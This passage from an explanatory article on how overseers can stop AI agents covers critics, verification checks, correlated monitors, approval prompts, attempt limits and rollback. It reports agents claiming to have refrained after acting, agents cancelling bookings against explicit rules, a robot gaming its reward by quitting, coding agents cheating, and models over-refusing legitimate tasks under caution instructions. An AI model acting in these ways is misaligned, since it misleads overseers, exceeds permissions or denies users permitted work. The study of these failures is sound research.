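With these numbers, and ignoring the small penalties for each action, declaring success earns more than stopping whenever the chance of success is above about 29%, a surprisingly low threshold. To raise it to 90%, the penalty for a false declaration would have to be 6.75. But a larger penalty could make the robot too reluctant to declare success. Even with the existing penalty, longer training led the robot to keep checking tasks it had already completed until it ran out of requests. The share of episodes that ended in a declared success fell from about 60% to 44%, while actual success stayed near 65%.

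In another experiment, the researchers replaced the physics critic with a predictor that read the robot model's internal activity. After about 70 rounds of training, the robot began to quit attempts that were failing, which avoided the penalties for running out of requests and for false declarations. It then started quitting attempts it could have won. By the end it quit every episode, and none of the 240 test episodes succeeded. In the last training round, the predictor's average estimate was 1% and the success rate was 0%, so the estimate was almost perfectly calibrated, but only because the robot always failed. A version with no critic also quit more and more often, though the change was slower, so the rewards for quitting also contributed.

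### Failures unlike those in training

All these methods learn from labelled failures. Other evidence suggests that such learning can be narrow. Retrained Go programs lost to new kinds of ring, and a robot world model trained on verified failures still couldn't detect shaking on contact. How these methods handle an unfamiliar failure depends on where the labels come from.

Intrinsic fear can make matters worse if its definition of catastrophe leaves out a kind of accident. The danger model is trained to treat every step as safe unless it comes shortly before a defined catastrophe, so it learns that the steps leading to the omitted accident are safe.

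When a classifier learns from a person's labels which states are irreversible, the person could recognise a new kind of failure, but the labels arrive only when the agent is reset. In the running task, nobody resets the agent unless it asks for help. If the classifier mislabels an unfamiliar trap as reversible, the agent doesn't ask and never gets the label that would correct the mistake. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that failures first met late in training can greatly delay the next request.

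The hospital method labels only the final outcome, so it doesn't need a list of causes. But its networks were trained only on patients with one condition, and Killian and colleagues note that other illnesses may have different dead ends. The penalty for rarely recorded treatments doesn't help when an unusual illness produces familiar measurements.

Confidence training also uses the final outcome, which covers every failure that the task's grader can detect. The physics critic uses exact but narrower data, limited to positions and grasp states. If a cup cracks without moving, none of these values changes, so nothing in the data would lower the estimate.

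The best evidence that something carries over is how the robot behaved after training with that critic. On 250 scenes from a benchmark that it had never trained on, its success rate rose only from 16.8% to 21.6%, but its false declarations of success fell from 45 to 16. Many of these failures were probably familiar ones, such as missed grasps in new surroundings. The robot may also have learned a habit of checking its work, which doesn't depend on recognising a particular failure. In one published episode, it put a bowl on a plate, then measured the distance between their centres and declared success only after finding it within the allowed 2 cm. Such a check can reveal a misplaced bowl whatever caused the error, as long as the robot measures the right thing.

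## Which stop signals do not depend on the agent's own estimate?

The robot that measured the distance between a bowl and a plate didn't need an accurate estimate of its own success. An overseer can likewise stop other agents using evidence or rules that don't depend on their confidence. But someone has to decide in advance what to measure, which actions need permission or how long a run may last.

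### Checking the environment

For many software tasks, a short program can check the result. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives examples such as comparing a customer-service database with the required one, or running the tests on a piece of code. Such a program needs access to the environment and an exact description of success. It can confirm from a database that a refund went through, but it can check whether the customer was entitled to the refund only if someone has written the refund policy in a form it can apply.

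Some reports require checking the agent's work as well as its result. An agent may report that a company has no written review of an outage without having searched where the company keeps such reviews. According to *GroundEval* (2026), checking such claims requires a machine-readable record of what the agent was allowed to see, what it searched and when each document existed.

If nobody can write an exact check, another model can inspect the environment to judge whether the agent succeeded. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on 516 recorded runs of web searches, file and database tasks, and office software. Judges that could gather evidence with tools beat judges that only read the record by 0.13 on the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted runs that succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. The judges with tools still averaged only 0.72, whereas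 accepting every run would score 0.67 if half the runs were successes.

A separate judge can sometimes tell whether the agent succeeded just by reading the record of its run, provided the record shows the outcome. On four sets of phone tasks in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), LLM judges chosen for their results on other tasks were right 86–92% of the time. Some of their errors came from changes that the screen didn't show, such as an item deleted from a database.

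Other outcomes take too long to check. Nobody can tell within an hour whether a marketing plan will raise sales. An overseer can check that the plan's figures match the company's accounts, but a plan can pass every such check and still fail.

### Why a second monitor may add little

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, the share of failures that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

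Now suppose half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause that defeats both. That cause is present in 10% of failures. In the other 90%, each monitor must miss one failure in nine to bring its total to 20%, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20. Both then miss

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

The second monitor catches 44% of the failures that the first one missed, instead of 80%. If every further monitor has the same weakness, the share that all of them miss never falls below 10%:

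| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A second model that reads the same transcript as the first can make the same error because of what they both read. When an agent built a website in the wrong folder, any number of careful readers could have missed the mistake for most of the run. This explanation fits Advani's finding that false success made up only 3% of failures where the simulated customer could check the result.

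Models also share errors that don't come from missing evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five smaller models had an average error correlation ρ of 0.21. By the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), their votes carried about as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges. The responses were not agent transcripts, so the exact figures may not apply to judging agents.

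Choosing a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper class of judging models made many of the same errors as general language models. Judges whose errors overlap less can still do worse together if they are less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models shared few errors with the smaller ones, but a majority vote of six leading and five smaller judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different companies.

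An overseer learns more from a second source of evidence than from a second reader of the same evidence. But even a second source can be wrong for the same reason as the agent. For example, a database check can miss the agent's mistake if both use the same wrong order number.

### Pausing when a precondition is missing

In June 2026 a proposal went further and took confidence out of the decision to pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, have software check each action's requirements just before the agent carries it out. A missing requirement blocks the action, however confident the agent is. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

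| What is missing | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A request to "give Sarah a bonus" doesn't specify which Sarah or how much | The agent asks for those details |
| Verification | A previous command may not have worked | The agent makes one limited check, then continues or hands over to a person |
| Authority | Nobody has approved this particular payment | The agent describes the payment and asks for approval |

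The unconfirmed folder in the Gemini CLI case was a verification gap, and the altitude check that Schiaparelli lacked is also a precondition.

The researchers tested the idea in 144 simulated situations in personnel and server management. In 120 of them something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied it. Seven models worked without a safety policy, with a written instruction to pause, or with the software check. The table shows four of the models.

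| Model | Hazards stopped: no policy | Instruction | Software check | Authorised actions completed: no policy | Instruction | Software check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 83% | 90% | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63% | 88% | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 76% | 90% | 29% | 8% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 82% | 91% | 46% | 63% | 92% |

The software check stopped the most hazards for every model. The written instruction made GPT-4o almost useless, because the model kept asking for confirmation the user had already given.

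These results are preliminary. With only 24 authorised situations, a completion rate of 92% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 74% to 98%. The researchers also sorted the hazards into the same three kinds of gap that the software looks for, so the test doesn't measure how well the software would handle a hazard nobody had listed. Similarly, a rule against pushing boxes into empty corners in Sokoban would prevent only the simplest dead ends.

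The method also relies on model judgement. A separate copy of GPT-4o decided whether the user had given approval, and it could share blind spots with the agent. The information check tests whether each required field is present, so a guessed employee number could pass.

False alarms would be common if hazards were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are hazardous and the software performs as it did with GPT-4o. It would stop 18 hazardous actions and about 82 authorised ones, so only 18% of the pauses would be justified. Each pause also takes time. The verification step in the test could retry five times at half-second intervals. That delay hardly matters for a payroll change, but it would have been long for a lander whose thrusters ran for only three seconds.

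Someone also has to write the requirements for every tool. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this manageable for a small, fixed set of tools but a serious burden for a company with hundreds.

### Do agents hold back without such a check?

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task changes one detail of the request, the environment or the tools so that the agent should refuse or ask a question.

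The changes cover eight scenarios. Five are detectable before the agent starts: missing information, an ambiguous request, contradictory requirements, unusually high stakes and inadequate tools. Three appear only during the work: a failing tool, conflicting evidence and a newly discovered risk. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

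None of the 17 models reached 60%. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the critical action and then reported that they had refrained or raised the problem. GPT-5.1's rate was about 10% on tasks that required changing something. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

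The 2.6% is an inexact measure of late recognition because some models mentioned a problem first and acted anyway. For the three scenarios in which the problem emerges during the work, Liu and colleagues located the first tool result that revealed it. The agent acted before that result in only 3% of the failures. In 23% it never uncovered the problem, and in 74% it went ahead after the evidence had appeared.

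The researchers interpret the 74% mainly as a failure to comply, not a failure to notice, but evidence in a tool's output doesn't prove that the model recognised what it meant. Either way, an overseer could often have used software to act on the same evidence. In one task, the instructions prohibited cancelling a booking unless a verification tool succeeded, and the tool always returned an error. GPT-5.5 called it five times and then cancelled. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the user's account instead and cancelled. A cancellation tool that refused to run without a successful verification would have prevented both cancellations.

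A strict instruction to be more cautious raised Gemini 3 Flash's score for getting both tasks right from 40% to 63%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59% to 51%. Opus's score fell because it held back on 41% of legitimate tasks, up from 19%.

### Approval by a person

A person who must approve each action can stop an agent that is confidently wrong, if they have time to look and the request shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Answering 300 prompts at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes.

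In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust.

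People may pay more attention to each approval prompt if they see fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, cut prompts by 84%. That would reduce 300 prompts to 48. Some products instead ask a person to approve a whole plan at the start, but the person can't know then whether its second step will fail.

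Users who approve an agent's actions automatically can still be watching it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Limits on time and cost

A fixed limit needs no judgement about how a run is going. It caps the detection lag, but it also ends slow runs that would have succeeded.

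Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for how a limit affects risk. At each attempt, let s be the chance that the agent finishes the task, g the chance that it stops safely and e the chance that it causes an effect outside its approved limits. If these chances stay constant and h = s + g + e, the probability of such an effect within K attempts is

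F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose a task is impossible, so s = 0, and each attempt has a 1% chance of causing harm:

| Agent | Risk within 10 attempts | Risk within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops by itself | 9.6% | 63% |
| Has a 5% chance of stopping at each attempt | 7.7% | 17% |

The limit on attempts matters most for an agent that doesn't stop by itself. To keep that agent's risk below 5%, the overseer could allow at most five attempts. In practice, the chances may change during a run, especially if the agent knows its limit.

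Choosing a limit this way requires measuring both stopping and harm, and studies rarely do both. Among 102 evaluations of agents, Bouke found that 87 recorded effects outside the approved limits or violations of the task's rules, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 did both. Seventy-nine counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure or didn't clearly separate the two. Some of the classifications are debatable, but counting every partial or unclear case raises the number that did both only from 20 to 27.

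Bouke discusses a benchmark of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Letting GPT-5 pass a task to a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. But the benchmark didn't record those handovers separately, so its results don't show how much of the drop came from the agent stopping.

The stop mechanism also needs testing. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 issued a command to abort its task, but a configuration error kept the command from working. The agent tried to give up seven more times.

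### Making actions reversible

A saved copy of the environment can make a dead end recoverable. A Sokoban player with an undo button, for example, can take back a push that traps a box in a corner. *AgentRewind* (2026) applies this to language-model agents by restoring both the environment and the agent's record of the task, while keeping information from the failed attempt.

The overseer still has to notice the failure while a state saved before it is available. If a board becomes a dead end at step 20 and the overseer notices only at step 34, the last ten saved states are all dead ends. The decision to restore must also not depend on the agent's confidence. It does in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), where the agent requests a return to an earlier state when it judges that its approach is not worth continuing.

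Restoring a computer to a saved state doesn't reverse what the agent did elsewhere. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. When it restarts from a saved state, it repeats the transfer under a new reference number. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems can trace and reverse the consequences of a bad record, and even fewer can undo outside effects such as payments.

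Designers can often identify irreversible actions before a run starts. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that can be undone and those that can't. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps needed to undo an action and makes them available for inspection before approval. Asking a person only about irreversible actions would reduce the number of prompts, though many of those actions, such as sending an ordinary email, are harmless.

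### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is safe only if the agent can stay where it is without causing harm. The Schiaparelli Mars lander couldn't stop during its descent, and a robot arm that loses power while holding a heavy object may drop it. For these machines, the stop signal has to trigger a prepared action, such as lowering the object, and that action also needs reliable information.

Software can also stop at a bad moment. If a time limit expires after an agent has withdrawn money from one account but before it has deposited the money in another, the money is missing until someone repairs the records. One remedy is to let the limit take effect only between complete transactions. Another is to prepare a compensating action for every step and run these actions in reverse order after a failure, as some of the systems described in *POLAR* do.

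The order of the steps also determines when an agent can stop safely. In the flight example, if the agent cancels the old seat first and then finds no suitable replacement, the traveller has no seat whether the agent stops or continues. If it secures the new seat first, an overseer can halt it at any point without stranding the traveller.
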